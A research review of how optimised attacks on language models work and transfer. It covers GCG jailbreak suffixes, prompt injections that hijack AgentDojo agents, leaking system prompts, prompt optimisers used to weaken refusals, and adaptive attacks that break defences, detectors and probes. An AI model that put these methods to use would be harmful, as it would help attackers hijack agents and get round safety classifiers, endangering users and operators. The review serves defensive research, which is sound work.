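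Like a jailbreak suffix that suppresses the contribution of the request, the prefix makes the original words matter less. But the retrieval program uses the average of all the tokens' final vectors, not the vector just before a reply, so the prefix also counts directly. Five prefix tokens in front of a 20-token question make up a fifth of the average, even if they don't change the question's own vectors. An attack on this system therefore doesn't need to dominate the template tokens. Hu and colleagues' traces are also examples rather than measurements over many attacks.

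Prompt injection is a closer comparison, because the attack text again has to influence what the model writes. *IterInject* (2026) examined 90 injections against an agent running on Qwen3.5-27B, of which 28 succeeded, 30 partly succeeded and 32 failed. Successful injections drew more attention than failed ones in a few attention heads between layers 31 and 47. Blocking attention to the injected text in those layers reversed 32% of the successes, compared with 14% in early layers and 11% in late ones. With only 28 successes, that is about nine, four and three cases.

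As the researchers lowered attention to the injected text in successful cases, the share of outcomes that reversed rose from 4% to 36%. As they raised it in failed cases, that share rose from 16% to 47%. Attention therefore had a causal role, but many injections succeeded or failed regardless of it.

Other work on injection uses the same competition for attention. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) builds an attack objective from the model's attention to make injections stronger. *BASIS* (2026) reads individual attention heads to detect whether a prompt contains an injection and whether the injection has worked. Neither depends on the injected instruction being harmful.

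These studies suggest that many optimised attacks compete with the user's or operator's text for influence over the reply. This similarity is fairly general, since ordinary instructions also work by attracting attention and we should expect a successful injection to do the same. The block that stopped nearly all of Ben-Tov and colleagues' jailbreaks covered every layer of a small model, while the one in *IterInject* covered a band of layers in a much larger model. The difference between nearly all and 32% therefore can't show that attention matters more for jailbreaks than for injections.

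### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have traced how optimised attacks with different goals work inside the same model. The evidence on jailbreaks comes mainly from GCG suffixes on chat models, the retrieval evidence from a base model, and the injection evidence from an agent. Differences between these results could therefore come from the goal, the search method, the model or the measurement.

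A direct test would use GCG on one chat model, with the same number of attack tokens and search steps for each target. The target outputs could be an answer to a harmful request, a secret from the system prompt, a false statement, a command to a tool and a sequence of numbers. They should be matched for length and predictability. Researchers would also need to keep the failed attacks, to distinguish the effects of an attack on the model from the changes that occur only when it succeeds.

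They would then measure suffix push, orthogonal shift and dominance for every goal. If the attacks work the same way, dominance at the template tokens should predict success whatever the goal. If jailbreaks exploit something specific to refusal, they should push strongly along the refusal direction, while the number attacks should push only a little. Both could be true, which would mean that the attacks influence the reply through the same route but change different signals.

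Intervening on the model would test whether removing refusal causes the attacks to succeed. One intervention is to restore only as much of the refusal component as a suffix removed, since Arditi and colleagues showed that adding too much makes a model refuse even harmless requests. Suppose this stops 80% of the jailbreaks and 15% of the number attacks, while adding a random direction of the same size stops 10% of each. Removing refusal would then explain why most of the jailbreaks work, but hardly any of the number attacks.

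Blocking attention needs more care, because the goals differ in how long the model needs the attack text. It may need the suffix only for the opening of a jailbroken reply, but to produce an arbitrary number sequence it may have to attend to the suffix throughout. The experiment should separately block attention to the suffix from the template tokens and from the reply. If number attacks depended on attention from the reply and jailbreaks did not, the difference might come from how predictable the target is rather than from safety training. Running the attacks with harmless goals on the base model too would show which parts of the mechanism existed before that training.

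### Refusal in larger models

Most of these measurements come from models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. If refusal is less concentrated in a single direction in larger models, measuring how far a suffix pushes activations along that direction may be less informative about attacks on them.

The strongest 2026 evidence against a single refusal direction comes from GPT-OSS-20B. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tried to remove refusals on requests not used to find the direction. Removing a direction found at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and removing one found at the last token of the chain of thought changed none. Removing a direction averaged over the whole chain of thought eliminated 88% of refusals, but only by making the model write incoherent text.

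Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because Arditi and colleagues found a working direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-20B is smaller but reasons before it answers, which may give it more than one point at which to refuse. It also has a different developer and different training, and the experiment does not separate these possible causes.

Kwon's results do not show a trend with model size either. In Qwen models, a classifier that used all the activations predicted whether the model would refuse better than any single direction did. The classifier scored about 0.85 and the best single direction at most 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5. The gap stayed roughly constant from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. In SmolLM2, a small model from another developer, a single direction was enough to predict refusal.

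Model family also seems to matter. Ratnakar and Vats found that harmful and harmless requests separate only in the last layers of Llama-3.1 but about 40% of the way through Qwen-2.5. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) report that larger models resisted attacks on the refusal direction better than smaller ones when computing power was limited. That resistance could come from more thorough safety training or from a search that was too short, so it is not evidence that the larger models spread refusal over more directions.

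## Do attack methods and texts carry over from one goal to another?

Researchers can still get indirect evidence about whether jailbreaks and other attacks share a cause by taking something that defeats refusals and measuring how often it succeeds at another goal. They can rerun the search method with a new target, or reuse a finished text to see whether it also produces a behaviour it wasn't optimised for. Success with a reused method is weak evidence of a shared cause, because a search that can lower one loss can usually lower another. A text that works for both goals is stronger evidence, because the same words have overcome two different obstacles.

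### Jailbreak searches turned on agents

Hofer and colleagues used two methods designed for jailbreaks, GCG and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), to hijack agents. TAP needs only the target's replies. An attacker model writes candidate texts, a judge model scores the agent's response to each from 1 to 10, and the attacker model revises the candidates that scored best.

The tests ran in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle office files and email, bank payments, travel bookings and team chat. In each of these four areas, the researchers combined five user tasks with four attacker goals, which made 80 pairs in total. An attack counted as a success only if the agent had carried out the attacker's action, which a program checked by inspecting the simulated accounts afterwards. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the success rates were:

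| Method | A new text for each pair | One text for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% |

A plain instruction with no optimised text worked about 25% of the time in team chat, 20% in banking and almost never in the other two areas. Its overall success rate was about 11%, which GCG roughly doubled and TAP quadrupled.

GCG's gradient contributed little. In two of the four areas, a version that proposed token swaps at random succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with 25% for the standard version. The practice of testing many small changes and keeping the best did carry over from jailbreaking.

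TAP's success depended heavily on which model wrote the texts. When GPT-5-mini wrote them instead of GPT-5, the success rate for a single text used on many tasks fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. Refusal training also hindered the attacker, because the attacker model sometimes refused to write an injection or wrote one that included a warning to the agent about the attack.

Knowledge of the new goal matters too. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) used PAIR, the jailbreak search that TAP extends, to write injections against GPT-4o-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker model, PAIR succeeded 14% of the time, and 52% of the time when the attacker model also received strategies that another system had learned from earlier injections.

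Jailbreak methods need less adaptation when the attacker is the agent's own user, who wants it to do something harmful. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2025) tested agents that operate a web browser. After people reworded the requests, the GPT-4o agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours and the o1-preview agent pursued 63. The rewording explains only part of this result, because the agents also failed to refuse instructions that the same models refused in a chat.

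*AgentHarm*, a benchmark of 110 malicious tasks, also found both effects. Simple jailbreak texts from chat worked on agents after some adaptation, and the jailbroken agents could still complete multi-step tasks. But leading models often complied without a jailbreak. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a harm score of 82.2% for Mistral Large 2 on direct requests. Refusal training thus seems to carry over from chat to agent tasks less well than the attacks do.

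### Aiming at a promise instead of a command

GCG requires a target output. To hijack an agent, Hofer and colleagues chose a sentence in which the agent agrees to act, such as a statement that it will delete the files, rather than the exact command that the agent must issue to a tool. In a test on a smaller set of tasks, attacks that targeted the sentence succeeded about 13% of the time, compared with about 5% for attacks that targeted the exact command.

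A command is a hard target because it contains many tokens, and one wrong bracket or file name makes it useless. But the agent's prompt already describes the tools and the command format, so an agent that has agreed to act can usually write the command itself. If a search can raise every target token to a probability of 0.95, the agent will produce a 40-token command 13% of the time and a 12-token agreement 54% of the time. If the agent follows through on half of its agreements, targeting the agreement succeeds 27% of the time, about twice as often as targeting the command.

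This is the same shortcut as the target opening of a jailbreak, but many of the attacker's goals here were harmless in themselves, such as sending a friendly email. Forcing only the start of a reply therefore works even when safety training gives the model no reason to refuse. It works less well when the model must then carry out an exact action. TAP's judge model gave high scores to attempts that showed clear intent to obey, and on Qwen3-4B the model took the action the attacker wanted in only 52.3% of the attempts the judge rated as successes.

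### GPT-5 and texts from smaller models

GPT-5, a leading model at the time of testing, was much harder to hijack. TAP succeeded 4.5% of the time with a new text for each pair and 4.7% of the time with one text for many tasks. Within four attempts, however, TAP hijacked GPT-5 on 30% of the pairs with the texts meant for many tasks and on about 14% with the texts made for a single pair.

GPT-5 often asked for more details instead of acting, which stopped attacks that relied on nobody being there to answer. Texts that claimed authority over the agent worked well on Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5. The ones that succeeded on GPT-5 made the attacker's action look like part of the user's own task. Better refusals would do little against such a text, because it doesn't ask for anything forbidden or openly tell the agent to disobey.

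GCG texts that were optimised on Qwen3-4B and worked on it succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen3 models. Jailbreak texts transfer between models just as unevenly.

### Prompt-improvement tools used against refusals

Methods also carry over from ordinary goals to harmful ones. Developers use programs called prompt optimisers to find instructions that make a model more accurate at a task. Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, turned three of these programs, MIPROv2, GEPA and SIMBA, against refusals. All three come with DSPy, a free toolkit for building applications on language models. The programs looked for the system prompt

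$$s^* = \arg\max_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x, M(s, x))\big]$$

Here $M(s,x)$ is the model's reply to the request $x$ under the system prompt $s$, and $J$ is the score for that reply. If $J$ measures correctness, the formula describes ordinary prompt improvement. Shamsi and colleagues made it a danger score from 0 to 1, which GPT-5.1 assigned, and ran the search on 150 harmful requests from two public collections. The average scores were:

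| Model | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

These figures are average scores, not success rates, so 0.35 could mean that about a third of the replies were highly dangerous or that nearly all were borderline. GPT-5.1 both guided the search and graded the results, so some of the increase may come from prompts that exploit its grading errors. The researchers checked 25 scored replies by hand and agreed with the scores. The starting prompt told the model to always answer the question, which may partly explain Gemini's high initial score.

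The paper ranks GEPA above MIPROv2, but its figures show the reverse on the two open models. The programs also ran with different settings, so the results don't show which is the most dangerous. An attacker needs control of the system prompt to use any of these prompts. Developers who build on a model have that control, but users of a finished chatbot normally don't.

The experiment shows that an attacker can weaken refusals without gradients, gibberish or software made for attacks. A later paper, *REPRO* (2026), presents a dedicated attack tool that uses similar components but replaces measures of helpfulness with measures such as attack success and transfer.

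The same software can cause failures that have nothing to do with refusal. *GEPA* (2025), the paper that introduced the optimiser, reversed the score to search for an instruction that made a model worse at mathematics. The instruction was allowed to add distracting trivia, but not to contradict the task or leave out anything needed to solve it. Placing this instruction before every problem from a 2025 mathematics competition cut the share of correct first answers from 76% to 10%.

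GEPA can therefore raise accuracy, destroy it or weaken refusals, depending only on the score it optimises. The general view predicts this, but it would also happen if the prompts for each goal exploited a different weakness, because the search needs only a score it can improve.

Searching for a prompt can be easier in one respect when the goal is harmful. *FAPO* (2026) points out that an attack of this type succeeds if any one of many candidates works, whereas a developer's improved prompt has to keep working. Shamsi and colleagues averaged over many requests, which is closer to the developer's standard.

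### What a finished text contains

An attack text may have to both specify what the attacker wants and get the model to produce it. A text that forces a fixed series of numbers does both, so there is no reason to expect it to produce a different series. In a jailbreak, the request already specifies what the attacker wants. The attack text only has to get the model to answer, so the same text may also work on other requests.

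Most of the 1,200 GCG suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues made for single harmful requests also worked on some others. On Mistral-7B, *AnchorRep* (2026) found that suffixes worked on other harmful requests 51.3% of the time. Suffixes that did poorly at their own objective, with a final loss of 1.5 or more, worked on other requests more often, at 71.3%. The most widely effective suffix worked on 93.1% of them. Such suffixes can evidently help in ways other than making the target opening likely. Part of the effect may come from Mistral-7B's weak refusals, since suffixes from only ten search steps worked 30% of the time.

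These tests change the subject of the request, but the attack always has to overcome a refusal. The agent experiments changed the attacker's goal. Hofer and colleagues placed their reusable texts around a plain statement of the goal, so the same text could be used to send an email or move money. In the travel area, which the search had not used, TAP's texts kept most of their effect on Qwen3-4B but never worked on GPT-5.

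A jailbreak text can also bring an unintended behaviour with it. Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, changed GCG's loss to put more weight on the least likely tokens of the target, which are often words that set the format of a reply. They used this loss to find separate suffixes for jailbreaks and for leaking system prompts. It improved the results for both goals:

| Goal | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
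|---|---|---|
| Share of the system prompt's tokens recovered | 85% | 92% |
| Jailbreaks of Llama-2-7B-Chat | 66.0% | 99.5% |

The two gains aren't comparable, because the jailbreak search also penalised the word "I", which is common in refusals. As a side effect, each jailbreak suffix gave the answers to different harmful questions the same format. One that made replies look like the numbered steps of a theorem worked on 96% of new questions. So a suffix built only to impose a format might also act as a jailbreak.

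### Suffixes built from harmless replies

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Unleashing the Unseen*. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat write two sets of replies to 1,000 harmless prompts, one set in verse and the other as structured points, and used GPT-4 to remove anything harmful or of low quality. For each set, they then searched for a single suffix that made a model give the prepared replies, using no harmful requests or answers in the search.

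The researchers made each suffix both as real tokens and as vectors fed directly into the model. Vectors give the search more freedom, but nobody can type them into a chatbot. The researchers then added the suffixes to 500 harmless prompts, to see whether the style appeared, and to 520 harmful requests. People checked the styles, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the replies to the harmful requests.

| Suffix | Llama 2: style appeared | Llama 2: harmful replies | Mistral-7B: style appeared | Mistral-7B: harmful replies |
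|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse, tokens | 87.2% | 0% | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| Points, tokens | 86.8% | 67.8% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Verse, vectors | 94.2% | 3.8% | 92.8% | 89.0% |
| Points, vectors | 98.4% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 98.1% |

The Llama 2 results are the most informative because that model gave no harmful replies without a suffix. A suffix from harmless data was almost nine-tenths as effective as the best token suffix that Zhao and colleagues found by searching on harmful answers, which worked on 77.8% of the requests. This is strong evidence that a text made for one goal can produce another behaviour.

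The verse suffix, which serves as a control, made Llama 2 write in verse about as often as the points suffix made it write in points, but it had almost no effect on refusals. So an optimised suffix doesn't weaken refusals just by being strange or by controlling how the model writes. The comparison depends on a single suffix of each type and form, although Llama-3-8B showed the same contrast with vectors, at 5.4% for verse and 93.6% for points.

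Harmful answers often consist of steps, so a suffix that makes a list likely may also make a harmful answer likely. This could explain why the effect appears with bullet points and not with verse. The lists' opening words are another possible explanation. If most of the target lists began by agreeing to help, the search was optimising for nearly the same opening as a jailbreak search, even though the data were harmless. Optimising a suffix on lists that all begin neutrally would show how much the format contributes by itself.

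The researchers found a similar contrast without any suffix when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless replies. The model gave harmful answers to 0.5% of requests after training on ordinary replies, 4.9% after training on verse and 72.7% after training on structured points. The effect therefore doesn't require strange tokens. However, these replies came from the same data, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of the format from that of the opening words either.

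### Removing a refusal or outweighing it

A suffix could make a model answer by weakening its tendency to refuse, or by strengthening a competing tendency. Suppose a toy model refuses a request because refusing scores 5 and answering scores 3. The model will answer if a suffix cuts the score for refusing to 1 or raises the score for answering to 8.

Zhao and colleagues favour the idea that the suffix outweighs the refusal. They recorded the model's final activations for the harmful request alone, for the suffix alone and for both together, and measured how closely these correlated, with 1 being a perfect match. With the verse suffix on Llama 2, the activations for both together correlated at 0.95 with those for the request alone. With the points suffix, they correlated more closely with those for the suffix alone, at 0.78.

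The points suffix clearly had more influence, but the correlations don't show how it worked. The last activations largely determine the first word of the reply, so a suffix that makes the model start as it would for a harmless prompt should produce similar activations whether it removed the refusal or outweighed it. A better test would measure the refusal direction with and without the suffix, as Ball and colleagues did for GCG suffixes.

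The verse result shows that a suffix can impose a style without overriding refusal. Llama 2 could follow the verse suffix on harmless prompts and still refuse harmful ones, just as it had refused in imitation Shakespearean English in Geiping and colleagues' failed attack. A style seems to weaken refusal only when it makes the model more likely to give an actual answer.

### Jailbreak texts tried on other goals

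Zhao and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They searched for suffixes using 1,000 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then added those suffixes to harmless prompts. Some made the model reply in a recognisable style, such as simple computer programs, constant repetition or bullet points. The bullet-point suffix, which was made of real tokens, produced bullet points on 78.4% of harmless prompts and harmful replies to 77.8% of harmful requests.

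These examples show that a jailbreak text can change behaviour where there is nothing to refuse, but not how often this happens. The researchers picked suffixes whose replies had a visible style, and they acknowledge that some suffixes produced none. Chat models also write lists without being attacked, so the 78.4% figure would be more informative alongside the rate without a suffix. One suffix produced harmful replies to 93.5% of requests but led to its storytelling style on only 23.8% of harmless prompts, so a strong jailbreak does not need to impose a consistent style.

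The broadest test across goals was a public contest in 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, acting as agents, to break their rules in 44 scenarios. The goals included leaking private information, producing prohibited content and taking prohibited actions. Some groups of nearly identical texts worked for at least five goals and two models. One template, with a blank for the harmful task, worked for 58%, 50% and 45% of the goals on three Gemini models, and for 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B.

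This is good evidence that one text can overcome both refusals and an operator's rules. However, the attacker fills in the goal each time, and every goal in the contest required the agent to break a rule, so the results don't show that the template would help with a permitted task. Most successful attacks were specific to one goal and one model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) also reports reusable templates from a later prompt injection contest, but the participants may have written similar texts because they knew the same techniques.

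A technique can carry over to a new goal even when its wording does not. Ye and colleagues imitated a model's reasoning both for harmful requests and for attacks on agents, writing new text for each one. When placed in web pages, these imitations made agents upload a secret file 56% to 70% of the time. An ordinary injection worked no more than 2% of the time on most of the models and 26% of the time on one.

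A text that works for many goals may also disrupt the user's task more. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reused injection suffixes on eight combinations of user task and attacker goal from all four areas of AgentDojo. On GPT-4o-mini, the share of user tasks the agent still completed fell from 75% to 37.5%, equivalent to going from six of the eight to three. When the attacker's goal stayed the same, the suffixes interfered much less with the user's task. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed therefore has a reason to make a new text for each goal, even if an old one would work.

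No published study seems to have tested GCG suffixes that defeat refusals on the other goals in Geiping and colleagues' experiments, or the reverse. The most useful goals to test would be those the prompt can state, such as revealing the system prompt or granting a forbidden refund. If jailbreak suffixes helped with these as much as with harmful requests, they would be weakening a general tendency to decline, whereas if they helped only with harmful requests, their effect would be specific to safety refusals. Random suffixes of the same length would need the same tests, because models sometimes reveal their system prompt when asked without any attack text.

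## Do defences carry over, and how fragile are current safeguards?

If jailbreaks and other optimised attacks exploit the same weakness, defences against them should tend to fail together, and fixing that weakness might protect against attacks with different goals. If jailbreaks instead exploit a weakness specific to refusal training, better refusals should be enough to stop them. Both predictions are hard to test, because defences may also fail together if their designers all tested them only against weak attacks, and a fix for refusals can look sufficient until someone designs an attack to get around it. The most useful evidence therefore comes from attackers who knew what defence they had to beat.

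### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 jailbreak and prompt injection defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. They drew on four methods to find an attack suited to each defence. The first was GCG. In the second, a language model without safety training proposed attack texts and learned from the replies and a score by reinforcement learning. In the third, one language model rewrote promising texts and another scored the results. The fourth was a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. These attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences.

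Many of the tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the simulated environment in which Hofer and colleagues also attacked agents. The table compares AgentDojo's standard injection, which is the same for every defence, with the automated search, which made up to 800 attempts per scenario. The last column gives the share of ordinary user tasks that the agent completed. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last, which used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections.

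| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Second run of the agent as a check | 0% | 89% | 58% |
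| MetaSecAlign | Training against injections | 5% | 96% | 73% |

A low success rate for the fixed attack is weak evidence that a defence works. The fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini even with no defence, but the search hijacked the model in 75% of scenarios.

The defences slowed the search. Among successful searches on Gemini, the median number of tries before the first success was 13 with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. On the Llama model, training against injections raised the median from 14 to 37. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting and PIGuard also cut the success rate from 75% to just under 50%. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search to close that gap. They ran the search once per scenario, and its results vary a lot between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

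People did better than the search. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

### The same attacker with different goals

Two of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks. RPO adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its own internal representations of harmful content. Against RPO, the reinforcement learning attacker succeeded on 98% of its attempts and GCG on 96%. The reinforcement learning attacker succeeded on 100% of its attempts against Circuit Breakers.

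StruQ is a better test of whether the problem extends beyond refusals. It trains a model to follow instructions in one part of the prompt and ignore any in the part that holds data. Nasr and colleagues let their attacker put a prefix in front of the data to make the model output a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. The attack worked in every case they tried. The phrase was harmless, so the attack had no refusal to overcome.

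The attacker's training changed little between these goals. Against StruQ, the attacker was scored on how likely the model was to produce the target phrase. Against Circuit Breakers, the researchers combined a similar measure with a harmful-content classifier's rating. They used the same approach against Data Sentinel, an injection detector. There, a model that was supposed to judge a text's sentiment did spam detection instead, or the reverse, and it did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. In some runs against StruQ, the attacker learned to exploit the scoring rule without succeeding, so the researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand.

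These results confirm that failures are common across goals, as the general view predicts. They do not show whether defences carry over, because the researchers tested each defence only against the kind of attack it was designed for. Nobody tried StruQ on jailbreaks or Circuit Breakers on planted emails. A simpler explanation for the failures than a shared weakness in the models could be that many designers had trained or tuned their defences on known attacks.

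Nasr and colleagues say that their figures do not rank the defences, because the tests differ. In their view, one successful adaptive attack shows that a defence is not robust, but failed attacks cannot prove that it is, however many there are. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

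They also point to a possible remedy from research on image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect those networks for long, but training on new attacks optimised against the network as it learned did give some robustness, at least to attacks of the same kind. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a similar system for prompt injection, in which an automated attacker learns by self-play. OpenAI uses it to find weaknesses and make its models more robust before release. The paper also reports that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. A near-perfect score on those tests may therefore be no better evidence of robustness than the 0% result was for GPT-5 Mini.

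### What each kind of defence depends on

A defence can cover several attack goals only if attacks with those goals all share the feature it detects. The table shows what five kinds of defence could cover in principle, even if an attacker can get past them in practice.

| The defence depends on | Harmful answer to a user | Planted action by an agent | Leaked system prompt | False or endless output |
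|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-looking text | If the attack text is gibberish | If the attack text is gibberish | If the attack text is gibberish | If the attack text is gibberish |
| Harmful content | Yes | Only if the action looks harmful | Only if the secret looks harmful | No |
| Internal activations | Yes, with suitable training examples | Yes, with suitable training examples | Yes, with suitable training examples | Yes, with suitable training examples |
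| Source of the instruction | Only if a rule ranks above the user | Yes | Yes | Only if the attack text breaks a higher-ranked instruction |
| Limits on what the system may do | No | Yes | Can stop the agent sending the secret elsewhere | A length limit stops endless replies |

A perplexity filter rejects a prompt if another language model assigns its tokens too low a probability. It doesn't need to know the attacker's goal, so it could stop a GCG suffix whether the target was a harmful answer, a refund or a series of numbers. Cleaning up the text should also work across goals, since removing punctuation broke nearly all of Cherepanova and Zou's attack texts, most of which had harmless targets.

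Filters that flag unreadable text are the closest thing to a common remedy, but they counter a common search method without fixing any shared weakness in the model. Attackers can use readable text instead, as Freeman and colleagues did to make models get sums wrong and Hofer and colleagues did to hijack agents. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) makes the same criticism of these filters. Text filters also cannot detect the short sounds used to attack speech recognisers.

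Some defences target harmful content. They include refusal training and separate classifiers that read a request, a reply or both. A classifier that reads the reply doesn't need to recognise the attack text. It can block dangerous instructions whether the attack used a prompt written by a person, GCG or a prefill, so it could cover every kind of jailbreak. But it can't catch an attack that produces a friendly email, an unauthorised refund or a wrong sum, because none of these contains harmful content. Training for deeper refusals has the same limit.

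**Internal activations.** A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. In principle, developers can train one to detect anything they have examples of, including injections and leaks. But probes made for jailbreaks usually detect signs of harmful content or a weakened refusal, which may be missing when the attacker has another goal.

An attacker can also search for text that avoids the probe. JBShield looks for two such signals in the activations, and attacks based on GCG had a reported success rate of 0% against it in some settings. Derya and Sunar's adaptive version of GCG raised this to an average of 46.2% on Llama-3-8B. They then built a detector that compares the model's activations with the refusal direction at several layers and tokens. Their best adaptive attack on it succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. This is promising, though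 they designed both the detector and the attack. Nobody seems to have measured whether the detector also detects attack text that forces the model to output a number sequence, which probably depends on whether such text disturbs the refusal direction at all.

**The source of an instruction.** The instruction hierarchy, StruQ and Spotlighting try to make a model give less weight to text from untrusted sources. This can help against planted instructions and attempts to extract a system prompt, but not against a user's open request for something dangerous. MetaSecAlign and StruQ show that an adaptive attacker can defeat this kind of training even on the goal it was designed for.

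**Limits on actions.** Some agents plan their actions before they read any outside text, so a planted instruction cannot add a step. Nasr and colleagues did not test these defences because their attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios. They excluded no other group for this reason. They add that such agents can do fewer tasks, because many useful tasks require the agent to read something before deciding what to do next.

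### The model and the system around it

Leading developers now combine several of these defences, so a public service no longer relies only on the model's own refusals. A request can fail because the model declines it, a classifier blocks it, or the company has closed the account. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, and looks separately at refusals by the model and refusals by the developer's API.

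The distinction also matters when reading reports of what a model can be made to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often switches off the surrounding safeguards. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it did so to see what the model would attempt with nothing to stop it. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), also by AISI, warns that its results, again obtained with the safeguards off, do not reflect performance in public deployment. Such tests show what a model can do if its safeguards fail, but they don't measure how easily an outsider could make them fail.

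Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented safeguard of this type. They are separate models trained on artificial examples, which were written to follow a list of what is and isn't allowed. The current versions focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes four generations of the system. In the latest, a probe that needs little compute monitors the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every conversation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and their combined output determines whether the reply is blocked.

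For each generation, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from an unprotected model. Cunningham and colleagues call a method a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

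| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

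The cost has clearly fallen a lot, but the gain in robustness is harder to judge because the latest system faced the fewest attempts. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding at most one. The classifiers also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and prizes. The evidence suggests that the latest system is at least as strong as the first, and probably stronger.

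No participant in this programme found a single method that got either of the last two systems to answer all eight questions. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A contest therefore measures only what its participants could do in the time they spent on it.

This success is little evidence about refusal training itself, because a well-protected service can have a model whose refusals are still easy to defeat. Cunningham and colleagues compare systems built around different models partly because earlier work had found that the classifier mattered most to the whole system's robustness. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) state in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that they study probes because current methods of training a model to reject harmful queries are not robust enough.

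### Google's probes

Probes are attractive because they add little to the cost of running a service. They reuse activations that the main model has already calculated, whereas a second language model that reads every conversation can double the cost if it is as capable as the first. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probe performed about as well as a Gemini model prompted to do the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the prompted Gemini model only when the probe's score was inconclusive, about 8% of the time, appeared to produce fewer errors than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

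Google has put probes informed by the work of Kramár and colleagues into public versions of Gemini, but the researchers state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Ordinary changes in the input also caused problems. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on very long ones until the researchers changed the design, and they only partly solved the problem of conversations with several messages.

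Anthropic's results look much better, but the two companies tested different things. The Gemini probes read only the user's input, whereas Anthropic's system follows the reply as the model writes it. Harmful cyber requests also resemble the everyday work of network defenders, so it is harder to block one without the other. The comparison suggests that a filter that reads activations takes little compute, but not that reading them makes it resistant to attack.

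### How much effort an attack takes

Success rates of 0% or 100% don't show how much time, money and skill an attacker needs, which is what matters most for a public service. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two tests of leading systems released six months apart. In both, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes, using a weakness already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

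That is about 40 times as much effort, but only one working day for a specialist. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then. It also found that progress was very uneven. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up worked on some new systems, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. A model that was well protected against biological misuse could be poorly protected in other areas.

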